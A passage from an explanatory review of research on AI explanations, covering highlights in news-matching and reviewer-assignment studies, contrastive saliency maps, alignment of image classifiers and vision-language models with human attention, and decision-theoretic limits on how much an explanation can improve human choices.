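Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues concluded that the highlights did not improve decisions. The model was seldom wrong, so the alarming percentages in the last row come from few cases. A group that had neither highlights nor feedback scored just 14.3% on the same measure. The safest reading is that a good model was not enough to make its explanation useful. The study also used a different attribution method and a different task, so it doesn't show how SHAP would have performed in the news experiment with a better affinity model.

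In a smaller follow-up, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave people only cases that the model had got wrong, and warned them that it had probably made a mistake. The benefit of the highlights that participants described most often was help in finding the relevant part of the agreement. The right passage had apparently influenced the model, but its answer was still wrong. In a case like this, a model explanation can help in some of the same ways as a task-specific tool, because what influenced the model happens to be what the reader needs to look at.

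In a footnote, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest highlighting the words that the statement and the agreement share, without using the model. This would be close to the Co-occurrence method and would have been a valuable direct comparison, but they did not test it.

### Was it the information or the presentation?

SHAP and the task-specific methods differed in presentation as well as information. SHAP colored scattered words in two colors and many shades, while the task-specific methods colored whole sentences and used the colors to link them to the summary. People may have done better with the task-specific methods partly because that design was easier to read.

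Kim and colleagues considered a closer match, applying SHAP to one sentence of the summary at a time. They decided against it because the affinity model scores the whole summary against the whole article, so the natural use of SHAP is to explain that score. This choice suits a test of SHAP as people normally use it, but it leaves open whether simpler highlights would have been less harmful. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't simplify SHAP's output and that the effect of the number of highlights needs more research.

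The BERTSum result is a partial answer. BERTSum highlighted only three complete sentences per article, all in one color, and people still did about ten points worse than the control group. In the volcano example, BERTSum, like SHAP, failed to mark the river detail clearly. A clean layout is evidently not enough if the highlights lead readers away from the fact they need to answer the question.

BERTSum, which does not explain the affinity model, did almost as badly as SHAP, so the poor results were not limited to model explanations. Neither method was designed to find the details that distinguish one article from another.

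Other research supports the idea that the quality of highlights matters. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) examined how people classify documents when the highlights are helpful, neutral or misleading. According to *HoT* (2025), a paper on highlighting in language models' answers, the study found that good highlights reduced time and effort, while poor ones made people less accurate.

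Still, BERTSum's highlights lacked the winning design's colors, which linked each highlight to a sentence in the summary and may have helped people check the details one by one. To separate the effects, an experiment could show the Semantic sentences in a single color, or add up the SHAP values for each sentence and highlight the top three.

### A task that suited the winning method

The same researchers designed the task and the two methods that won. This isn't improper, since they argue that a tool should fit its task. But the result shows only that carefully made help worked on the task it was made for, and another team's task-specific tool could easily fail.

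The questions also suited a method that compares sentences. When a summary fit more than one article, the researchers added a fact from the right article to the summary, so the deciding detail always had a counterpart in that article, often in similar words. A reviewer's suitability for a paper is rarely stated so directly. It may depend on several publications taken together, on how recent they are, or on a skill that the reviewer's papers use but never discuss.

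If sentence matches reveal the right article so well, a computer could also use them to choose it. For example, a program could find the best match in each article for each sentence of the summary, then pick the article whose weakest match is the strongest. Kim and colleagues mention that the extracted information might improve the affinity score itself, but their experiment did not compare the Semantic group with such a program. If the program had scored well above 58.6%, the best help for this task would have been a better model, with no highlights. The case for helping a person is stronger when the person knows something the computer does not, as an editor may know that two researchers are rivals.

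### From news articles back to reviewers

Kim and colleagues began to return to the original problem by building R2P2, a tool for checking whether a reviewer suits a paper. It ranks the reviewer's previous papers by how similar their abstracts are to the new paper's, then shows pairs of similar sentences side by side. The editor can also select a sentence in the new abstract and see the most similar sentences in any of the reviewer's papers.

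They asked a few colleagues to use it to rate five pairings of papers and reviewers. The feedback was mostly positive, but it was informal, and nobody measured whether the ratings were accurate. The colleagues particularly liked the list of the reviewer's most relevant titles, a much simpler feature than the highlights. They also found that the sentence pairs were sometimes just the general opening sentences of two abstracts. These can be very similar, yet an editor learns little from them except that both papers are in the same field. Similarity worked well in the news task, where each deciding detail had a close match in one article, but for reviewers it may pick out what many candidates have in common.

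The researchers planned a controlled study with experts, and Chen and Talwalkar also announced tests in more realistic peer-review settings. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published results from such a study and no replication of the original experiment.

Most related work has tried to improve automatic matching. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh et al., 2025) compared matching algorithms using researchers' ratings of their own expertise on papers they had read. Kim and colleagues had suggested this dataset as material for the expert study. *Who Is a Better Matchmaker?* (Xi, Pi and colleagues) compared human and algorithmic assignment of judges at a Harvard startup competition, but did not test ways to help the person making the assignments.

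*MERIT* (2026) starts from the premise that finding reviewers by hand is no longer feasible at large AI conferences, some of which receive more than 10,000 papers at a time. It trains a language model to list the kinds of expertise a paper requires and look for evidence of each in a reviewer's publications. Like the Semantic method, this checks one requirement at a time, but the model also makes the decision. An editor could use the list and the evidence to check the model's choice, but another experiment with people would have to test whether that leads to better assignments.

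## Why can an accurate explanation point the user to the wrong place?

Highlights can describe a matching score correctly and still send a reader to the wrong words. The following example shows why. Its subject comes from the volcano question in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the program and all the numbers are invented.

### An invented matching program

Suppose a summary mentions a volcano, an evacuation and a rising river. A program scores how strongly each article covers each detail, multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds up the results. Article A is the right match because it has all three details. Article B has more about the volcano but nothing about the river.

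| Detail | Weight | Value in A | Value in B | Adds to A's score | Adds to B's score | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Evacuation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| River rose | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | | 8.5 | 9 | −0.5 |

The program ranks the wrong article first, by 9 to 8.5.

When a score is a plain sum like this, what one detail adds doesn't depend on which others are present, and the Shapley value has a short formula:

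$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of the detail, $x_i$ is its value in the article, and $b_i$ is the value used when the detail is unknown. Setting every $b_i$ to zero compares the article with an empty page. For article A, the volcano then gets 5, the evacuation 3 and the river 0.5, which are 59%, 35% and 6% of the score. This attribution is faithful, because the numbers add up to the score and deleting the river would lower the score by only 0.5. But the river alone determines the match, and a screen that used darker shades for larger contributions would show it as the palest of the three.

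Because the user is choosing between A and B, we use B's values as $b_i$ in the formula instead of an empty page's. This gives the last column of the table. The evacuation's number becomes zero because both articles cover it equally. The river's number was a tenth the size of the volcano's and is now half, and it is the only one that favors A. A user who notices this has a reason to look for the river in both articles, and will then find the answer.

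The direct comparison reveals the detail but still reflects the program's error. The numbers add up to −0.5, which favors B, and the largest still belongs to the volcano. Someone who reads them as a measure of what matters will choose the wrong article. The program would favor A only if the river's weight were above 1. If that weight were zero, every faithful attribution would give the river zero, whatever the comparison, and the user could discover the detail only by reading the articles or using a tool that doesn't depend on the program.

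A more accurate program would not necessarily give more useful explanations. If the river has a weight of 2, A wins 10 to 9, but the attribution that compares A with an empty page still ranks the river last, at 20%.

Much of the explanation may also repeat what the user already knows, which can't change their choice. Anyone who has read the summary knows that it concerns a volcano and an evacuation, yet those two details account for 94% of A's original score.

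*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) makes a more general argument that separates understanding how a model decides from understanding what the right answer is and where the model goes wrong. An explanation computed from a model can help with the first. It can't improve a person's understanding of the other two unless the person brings some knowledge of the task, because it contains no information about them beyond what the model itself contains. In the example, the reader needs to know that a matching article should contain every detail in the summary. Even a small bar for the river is a useful hint to a reader who knows this, while a reader who doesn't will see only support for B in the chart.

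### Which question does a saliency map answer?

Saliency maps for images can also answer a different question from the one the viewer has in mind. Suppose a map of a husky photograph highlights the texture of the fur. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) points out that this texture may matter for telling a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to telling a dog from a cat. The map looks the same either way, so a viewer who doesn't know which comparison it explains can easily misread it.

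Their taxonomy sorts maps by two properties. The reference frame is what the map compares the prediction with. A pointwise map addresses "Why husky?" without naming an alternative, while a contrastive map addresses "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Granularity is how broad the category is, as in "Why husky?" and "Why dog?". The properties can be combined, and each combination calls for a different calculation. In the table, $f$ is the model's score for a class, such as "sports car":

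| Question | Quantity to explain |
|---|---|
| Why a sports car? | $f_{\text{sports car}}$ |
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | $f_{\text{sports car}} - f_{\text{convertible}}$ |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | $f_{\text{sports car}}$ minus the sum of the other cars' scores |
| Why a car? | Sum of all the cars' scores |
| Why a car and not a truck? | Sum of the cars' scores minus the sum of the trucks' scores |

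We can apply most attribution methods to the quantity on the right instead of a single score. Features that raise the scores for "sports car" and "convertible" equally then cancel out, as the evacuation did when we compared the two articles.

In one of the paper's examples, the group has ten kinds of car, so the formula in the third row subtracts the other nine scores from the sports car's score. If wheels add one point to every kind of car's score, they contribute 1 − 9 = −8, and a map could mark them as strong evidence against a sports car. Subtracting the average of the other nine scores instead would cancel the wheels' contribution.

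Elisha and colleagues tested whether maps are faithful to their questions by blacking out the most highlighted pixels, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and tracking the model's probabilities. If a map explains why the model labeled a picture "car" and not "truck", hiding the highlighted pixels should make "car" less probable and "truck" more probable. They ran four tests of this kind on four image classifiers and three sets of photographs.

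Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that three of the four researchers had helped develop, performed best. In the test for distinguishing two classes, it scored 25.1 with one common network, compared with 15.9 for a version of SHAP. Maps of whole groups generally scored higher than maps of single classes, but the two kinds of map were tested with different formulas, so their scores are not directly comparable. Elisha and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that groups are easier to explain faithfully.

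The paper motivates its taxonomy by what users want to know, but its tests involved no users, and it leaves usefulness for particular tasks to future work. The experiments also always used the second-highest-scoring class in the same group as the alternative, but a user may want a different comparison. A doctor worried about a rare disease, for example, wants to compare the model's diagnosis with that disease, even if the model ranks it tenth. So a designer who chooses a contrastive map still has to find out which contrast the user needs, or let the user select it.

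### What people and image classifiers rely on

The invented program gave the river far less weight than a careful reader would. To measure such disagreements in real models, researchers need a record of what people consider important. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses a record from an online game called ClickMe. The player uncovers parts of a picture to help a partner, here a neural network, recognize the object as quickly as possible. The parts that players choose most often form a map of what people think matters. The game had produced maps for 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image classifiers.

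Fel and colleagues compared the human maps with saliency maps from 84 networks, which they computed from derivatives, as in the earliest saliency method. They measured the correlation between the human and network maps' rankings of the pixels, then divided it by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means that a network's map matches the human map as closely as the maps from two halves of the players match on average.

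DenseNet121 had the highest score for alignment with people, at only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, ConvNext, classified 85.8% of the test images correctly but scored 22% for alignment, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the 84 networks did no better than a single fixed map, the average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the center of the picture. People tended to choose the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, and they used less of the background than the networks did.

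The pattern also appeared in a smaller set of maps from a version of the game with two human players. In another experiment, 199 people saw pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each showed an animal. The network whose decisions most resembled theirs again had just 63% accuracy on ImageNet.

The decline has at least two possible reasons. The newer networks may have found good visual clues that people don't use, in which case an unfamiliar highlight in an explanation could be worth studying. Or they may have learned accidental patterns in ImageNet, which would make such a highlight a warning. Fel and colleagues considered the second reason at least as likely as the first.

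#### Training a network to use human clues

The decline turned out to be avoidable. Fel and colleagues developed a training method, the neural harmonizer, that penalizes a network for wrong classifications and also for saliency maps that differ from the human ones. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, it minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \bigl\lVert z(P_i(m))^{+} - z(P_i(h))^{+} \bigr\rVert$$

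Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification error, $m$ is the network's map, $h$ is the human map, and $\lambda$ weights the difference between the maps. $P_i$ shrinks both maps to a coarser scale, so the comparison covers broad regions as well as fine detail. The function $z$ gives each map an average of zero and a standard spread, and the plus sign keeps only the values above average. The network's map therefore has to match the human map on which regions are important, but not on how the unimportant ones rank.

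Training a vision transformer, a common type of image network, in this way raised its alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. Alignment also rose in the three other networks trained this way. Accuracy rose in two of them and barely changed in the third.

Some of the gain in alignment was to be expected, because the training rewarded the network for what the score measures. The harmonized networks also became more like people in the experiment with partly hidden animals, which is more informative because that experiment was not part of their training. The researchers did not try the method on the largest models of the time.

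*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a later review of the field, describes a similar trend on three benchmarks of how well networks match primate perception and brain activity. The match once improved as networks got better at recognizing images, but it is now leveling off and in some cases getting worse. Two of the three authors had also worked on the ClickMe comparison, so this is not entirely independent confirmation.

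#### Is a mismatch a fault?

One reason to want networks that use human clues is that their explanations might be easier to understand. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reported that attribution maps helped real users find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. The thesis considers two possible reasons. The models may need to reason more like people, an idea that led to the harmonizer. Or the maps may leave out too much, since they show where a model found something important but not what it found there. If the second is right, a map could match human clicks perfectly without showing the user what the model found in that spot.

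A developer may also learn more from a mismatch than from agreement. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained two networks to read handwritten digits in pictures with a small colored square in one corner. Each digit had its own color in one network's training pictures, while the colors were random in the other's. Both networks were right about 98% of the time or more on test pictures where the color matched the digit, so accuracy on those pictures didn't reveal a problem. When the colors were random, the network trained with matching colors was right only 46% of the time.

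The developer could have noticed the problem from the saliency maps, without that second test. For the network trained on the color code, the most important pixel was in the colored square in 93.7% of pictures. It was on the digit in only 4.8%, compared with 69.9% for the network trained with random colors.

In the digit experiment, the top pixel never fell in the square when the color was random. Saliency maps did worse in Clark and colleagues' test with watermarks, which the maps highlighted whether or not the network had learned to use them. A small square away from the digit may be an easier case than a translucent mark across a photograph.

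The harmonizer rewards a network for having human-looking maps, which may make those maps a less reliable sign of what the network has learned. A developer who uses maps this way would then need another check, such as changing or hiding the suspected clue and watching the output.

### Human gaze and vision-language models

Many current AI systems are vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and respond in words. Three studies from 2026 compare these models with recordings of people's eye movements, but they don't all measure the same thing.

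One kind of map uses internal attention, the numbers inside the model that control how much each region of the picture contributes to a given step of the calculation. This map shows something about how the model works, but one step is only part of how it reaches an answer. The other kind comes from asking the model for the coordinates of where someone would look. Those coordinates may predict human gaze well without showing what the model relied on for any other task.

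#### Agreement depends on the goal

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) presents both kinds of map side by side. The study tested two models with publicly available weights, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, on 4,887 photographs of everyday scenes. For each photograph, it used existing recordings of ten people searching for an object, such as a bottle or a clock, and ten others studying the scene for a memory test. Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked where they would look.

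The table shows how closely Qwen's maps correlated with the gaze of each group:

| Was the object there? | Qwen's instruction | Kind of map | People searching | People memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Search | Prompted | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Yes | Search | Internal | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Yes | Memorize | Prompted | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Yes | Memorize | Internal | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| No | Search | Prompted | 0.45 | 0.19 |
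| No | Search | Internal | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| No | Memorize | Prompted | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| No | Memorize | Internal | 0.29 | 0.42 |

In every row, Qwen's maps matched people who had the same goal better. Gemma's maps showed the same pattern. So whether a model looks where people look depends on what the people are trying to do. DeepGaze II, a program trained on recordings of human gaze, had a correlation of 0.46 with people memorizing these scenes, about the same as Qwen, but only 0.24 with people searching for an object that was present.

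Agreement was 0.73 partly because both people and the model could find the object and point to it. The pictures without the object are a harder test, because the model has to work out where a bottle, say, would normally stand. Agreement was lower on these pictures but still clearly depended on the goal.

The internal maps agreed less well with human gaze than the prompted maps, even though Zhang had chosen which model layers to use by checking them against human gaze in 54 other pictures. For Gemma, the gap was especially large in the memory task with the object present, where the prompted map scored 0.43 and the internal map 0.13. A designer who wanted to know where people look would do better to use the prompted map.

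But the answer to such a question doesn't show how the model solved the task. When the object was missing, Qwen's written reasoning often began with that conclusion and only then listed places where the object might have been. The order of the list also had almost nothing in common with the order in which people searched. A search tool that displayed this list to explain why it reported no bottle would mislead the user.

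#### High scores from simple maps

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four small captioning models on the same data and studied their internal attention. Two produced words with an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from one word to the next. The other two used a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The models captioned 200 photographs in two ways, describing the scene or saying what a person in it was paying attention to. Forty-nine people did one of these tasks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

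The LSTM models' attention matched people's gaze 81% to 89% as well as one person's gaze matched another's, and the Transformers' attention 47% to 74% as well. These percentages sound high partly because people agreed so little with each other. The average correlation between two people's gaze maps was 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in the other.

The models with the best scores also differed from people in other ways. People concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 of the picture's 196 regions, while the LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over all of them. They could still score well because the score depended only on how the regions ranked, not on how much attention differed between them. Their attention also changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did, whereas the Transformers' more concentrated attention changed more.

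Some simple maps beat all four models. When the task was to describe the scene, a map of where people had looked in the other photographs, mostly near the center, reached 94% of the human level. When the task was to say what someone was attending to, an outline of every person in the picture reached 98%. The models' attention contained some information about individual pictures that the center map lacked, but correcting for the center reduced the top model's scores from 89% in both tasks to 68% and 54%. Any claim that a model attends to the same things as people therefore needs a comparison with simple maps like these.

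#### Asking a model where people will look

Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, used only prompted maps. Ten students looked at 33 pictures, each for ten seconds. The pictures showed streets, corridors and other places, some with possible dangers. The students expected to be asked later which pictures they liked most and least. GPT-4o was prompted to predict where people would look, and its maps had an average correlation of 0.52 with the students' gaze. Two versions of Gemini and one of Claude scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

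The paper sometimes calls these maps "risk heatmaps", but neither the students nor the models had to look for risks. The prompt asked for a prediction of free viewing. It also told the models to prioritize faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and readable text, and to favor the center slightly, so some of the agreement comes from the researchers' knowledge of where people look. The study compared the models with chance but not with a simple center map. Its results suggest that a general-purpose model can predict gaze fairly well, but they don't show what the model would rely on if someone asked it whether a street was safe.

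### Would a more human map be more useful?

A map that highlights exactly what the user would have looked at anyway gives them nothing new, so agreement with people is not enough to make an explanation good. Someone comparing the volcano articles would probably notice the volcano first, but they need the highlight on the river. Predicting where people will look could help a designer find details that people are likely to miss, but none of the three gaze studies tested this.

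*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) tested whether human-made maps help people more than computed ones. Forty people answered questions about short passages and, for some of the questions, highlighted the words that explained their answers. The researchers computed maps for a language model's answers with two attribution methods, integrated gradients and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The human and computed maps overlapped by 16% to 24%, depending on the method and on whether the person and the model had both been right or wrong. To make the two kinds look more alike, the researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words in each computed map, about as many as people had highlighted.

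A new group of 136 people took part in the main experiment. Each of them saw eight passages with a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong, which the participants didn't know. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had made them. Some participants got written explanations instead of maps. The results for the others were as follows:

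| What participants saw in the passage | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Human-made map | 92 of 128 (71.9%) |
| LRP map | 87 of 120 (72.5%) |
| Integrated gradients map | 97 of 120 (80.8%) |
| Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 (71.7%) |
| No highlights | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Participants still rated the human-made maps as more helpful than either kind of computed map. They rated the human-made maps 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, although people with integrated gradients made the most correct judgments. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the unconvincing highlights may have made people check the answers more carefully. That would fit with the fact that judgments took longer with these highlights than with the human-made maps.

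With about 15 people in each group, the study was too small to detect modest differences or rule them out, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show that human-made and computed maps are equally useful. The one measurable advantage of the human-made maps over integrated gradients was speed, which could matter to a user with many answers to check. But just highlighting the answer in the passage was about as fast, and participants found it about as helpful.

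Pafla and colleagues suspect that people judge a map by whether it marks the words they would have marked themselves, which may be why people can like a map that doesn't help them. The researchers admit that they did the same when they first looked at the computed maps. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to make worse judgments (a correlation of −0.38), but half of the AI's answers were wrong, so anyone who trusted it was bound to do badly.

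Across all the groups, people recognized 95% of the correct answers as correct but only 48% of the wrong ones as wrong. In the group with human-made maps, the wrong answers were real mistakes made by people in the first part of the study. Those people had highlighted the words that seemed to support their answer, so a participant who followed the highlights could easily make the same mistake.

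## How much can an explanation improve a decision?

Pafla and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, but it is hard to say how bad that is without knowing how well anyone could have done with the same passages. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose calculating the best result that the available information allows, then comparing people's results with it. The calculation uses decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

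### A biopsy decision with and without a scan

Guo and colleagues describe a decision by the possible actions, the unknown state of the world, and the payoff for each combination of action and state. They also specify the signal, which is everything the person sees before choosing, and how often each signal occurs together with each state.

In one of their examples, a doctor can order a biopsy or wait, and the patient may or may not have a disease. A biopsy pays 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. Waiting pays a fixed amount, here 0.5. The probabilities in this table are invented:

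| What the doctor knows | Share of patients | Chance of disease | Biopsy pays | Waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Scan is positive | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Scan is negative | 60% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Without a scan, the best policy is to wait every time, for a payoff of 0.5. With a scan, the doctor should order a biopsy when it is positive and wait when it is negative, which pays 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 on average. In general, the best payoffs with and without a signal $V$ are

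$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid v\bigr]\Bigr] \qquad R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr]$$

Here $u(a,s)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in state $s$. The left formula gives the average payoff when we choose the best action for each value $v$ of the signal, and the right formula gives the average payoff when we choose one action for everybody.

The scan is therefore worth 0.12. If a doctor has been ignoring the scan and always waiting, highlights or any other reading aid can add at most 0.12, because nobody can get more than 0.62 using the scan. A doctor who ordered a biopsy for everyone would get 0.40 and could gain 0.22, but 0.10 of that would come from learning that waiting is better for the average patient, which doesn't require the scan.

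### Three ways to value an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. In the table, $X$ is the input, such as the scan, $A$ is the set of decisions people make without the explanation, and $B$ is the average payoff people actually get:

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ | The most that the input can add to the best choice made without it |
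| Human-complementary value | $R_X - R_A$ | The most that the input can add to the information already in people's decisions |
| Behavioral value | $B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$ | How much people's payoff changes when they get the explanation |

Suppose the doctor already recognizes three-quarters of the positive scans and never mistakes a negative one for positive. The doctor orders a biopsy for 30% of patients, and the payoff is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. The theoretic value is still 0.12, but the human-complementary value is only 0.03. Highlights on the scan might help this doctor catch every positive scan but also make one negative scan in six look suspicious. The payoff would then be about 0.583, so the behavioral value would be slightly negative.

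Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the theoretic value first, then collecting some decisions from people who don't see the explanation, and running the full experiment only if both show room for improvement. Using the same payoffs with hospital records and chest X-rays, they also happened to get a theoretic value of about 0.12. The "doctors' decisions" in that analysis came from rules applied to radiology reports, so the analysis illustrates the method but is not evidence about doctors.

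The best possible payoff is difficult to estimate for images and text. Each X-ray is unique, so a decision-maker who matched every X-ray to its past outcome would appear to make perfect decisions. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs, but the estimate then depends on how they group them. People who see the original X-rays may also notice details that the groups leave out, and could then do better than the estimate.

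The comparison also assumes that participants are trying to maximize the same payoff that the researchers use to score them. Hullman complains in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that experimenters often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and analyze the results with another. A participant who considers a missed disease far worse than a needless biopsy will order more biopsies, and will look irrational if the researchers count both errors equally.

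Even a clearly stated payoff may leave out something the user cares about. A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counselor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the AI explained that the physics department mistreats women, some students might enroll out of indignation. The explanation would worsen their decisions as measured by regret, but they may have had a right to it. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases like this, where the researcher has specified the wrong decision problem.

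### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

The most surprising result in the paper is that typical explanations are worthless to an ideal reasoner. Methods like SHAP calculate an explanation $z$ from the input $x$ and the model's prediction $\hat{y}$. Anyone who has both, and knows how such explanations relate to them, could work out $z$ alone. It therefore can't change the reasoner's beliefs about the state:

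$$P(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = P(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

If the reasoner's beliefs don't change, it chooses the same action and gets the same payoff. If $x$ includes everything the model uses, the prediction adds no information either.

This is related to the data processing inequality, a principle of information theory. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes it, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. This holds even if the processing involves chance, so the random deletions in LIME don't change the result.

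The proof assumes a reasoner who knows the true joint distribution, meaning how often every combination of input, prediction and state occurs, and who can do any calculation instantly and without error. No real person fits this description. A model may have learned from thousands of cases that its user has never seen, and its explanations can pass on some of what it learned. People also have limited time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of a program that turns a short number into a long string of digits. The string contains nothing new for an observer with unlimited computing power, but an observer with limited time can't tell it from random digits.

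The result applies equally to task-specific assistance. Kim and colleagues' Semantic highlights came entirely from the summary and the articles, which every participant could read. An ideal reader would have gained nothing from them, yet they helped real readers, presumably by reducing the searching and directing attention to sentences worth comparing. The result is therefore no reason to prefer task-specific assistance to model explanations. The choice depends on which saves more of the work that the user finds difficult.

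Evidence from outside the input can raise the limit itself. In the biopsy example, no way of displaying the scan could raise the best possible payoff above 0.62, but a perfectly reliable blood test would raise it to 0.70, because the doctor could order biopsies for exactly the 40% of patients who have the disease. The extra evidence may also come from the person, such as a doctor who has noticed something about the patient that isn't in the records. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore distinguishes the value of a model's output alone from its value when combined with what the person knows. A model that scores well on its own may add little if its output mostly covers what its user already knows.

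An explanation can also be designed to show users what they have missed. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP for this purpose. The adapted method, ILIV-SHAP, shows how the features affect the value that a prediction adds to the information already in people's own decisions. In an online experiment, people who saw ILIV-SHAP together with ordinary SHAP improved more over unaided decisions than those who saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation. Unlike SHAP, ILIV-SHAP depends on the user, because it needs examples of people's decisions as well as a model.

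### Random highlights and fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues applied their three quantities to two earlier experiments in which people classified short texts. Lai and Tan (2018) reported the first in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had written the fakes. A simple linear model classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each group had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and got a bonus for every correct answer.

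| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and highlights on the ten words with the largest weights | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without help, people did no better than chance, which left plenty of room for improvement. According to Guo and colleagues, even with the prediction, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. They estimated a gain of 10 percentage points from adding the highlights to the prediction and 8 from adding the similar reviews.

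But another group saw the prediction with highlights on randomly chosen words, and these highlights raised accuracy by 7 points even though they carried no information about which words mattered. They made people agree with the model more often. Participants followed its prediction on 73.4% of reviews with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Lai and Tan took the difference as a sign that people got some useful information from the real highlights.

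A rough calculation suggests that they didn't get much. If someone follows the model on a fraction $t$ of the reviews, whether or not it is right, their expected accuracy is

$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1-t)$$

For $t$ = 0.787, this is 71.2%, only slightly below the 72.5% that people achieved with real highlights. Nearly all of their accuracy could therefore have come from agreeing with a good model more often, even if they could not recognize its mistakes. Participants in this group followed correct predictions somewhat more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, whereas it was in the group with random highlights.

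Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the model was only 50% accurate, no better than chance. They still made better decisions than participants who saw the prediction with no statement about accuracy. Almost any extra detail seems to have made the model more persuasive. This improved accuracy here because the model was far better than the participants, but the same effect would do harm with a worse model. Participants would have been right 87% of the time if they had accepted every prediction, and no group came close to that.

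Highlights shown without a prediction raised accuracy slightly, and participants may have learned something real from them. One participant noticed in a practice example that the fake review was the one with the most "My's" and "I's", and looked for the same pattern in other reviews. This participant may have used the explanation to learn a pattern that the model had found, but needed the labeled example to see what the highlights meant.

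### When the model is no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, set up their experiment so that following the model blindly would not be the best policy. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative. The researchers chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which the model was right 84% of the time, close to the 87% and 85% that people had scored alone in a pilot study. Each group had about 100 participants, who learned after each review whether they had been right and could earn an extra bonus if their total accuracy exceeded 90%.

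The baseline group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. The other groups also saw highlights of one of these kinds:

- the words that most supported the model's answer ("Explain-Top-1");
- the words that supported each of the two possible answers ("Explain-Top-2");
- highlights for one answer when the model was confident and for both when it wasn't ("Adaptive");
- adaptive highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand ("Expert").

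People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time with the model's recommendation and confidence. The person and the model together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Adding the Explain-Top-1 highlights gave 88%, which was not significantly different. The highlights tended to help when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out. The researchers found a similar pattern with law school admission test questions, where the explanations were written arguments instead of highlights.

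Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, people shown Explain-Top-1 highlights were about 5% more accurate than the baseline group. People found most of the model's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to rely on the model less.

Here are the behavioral values that Guo and colleagues calculated for the two experiments, in percentage points of accuracy:

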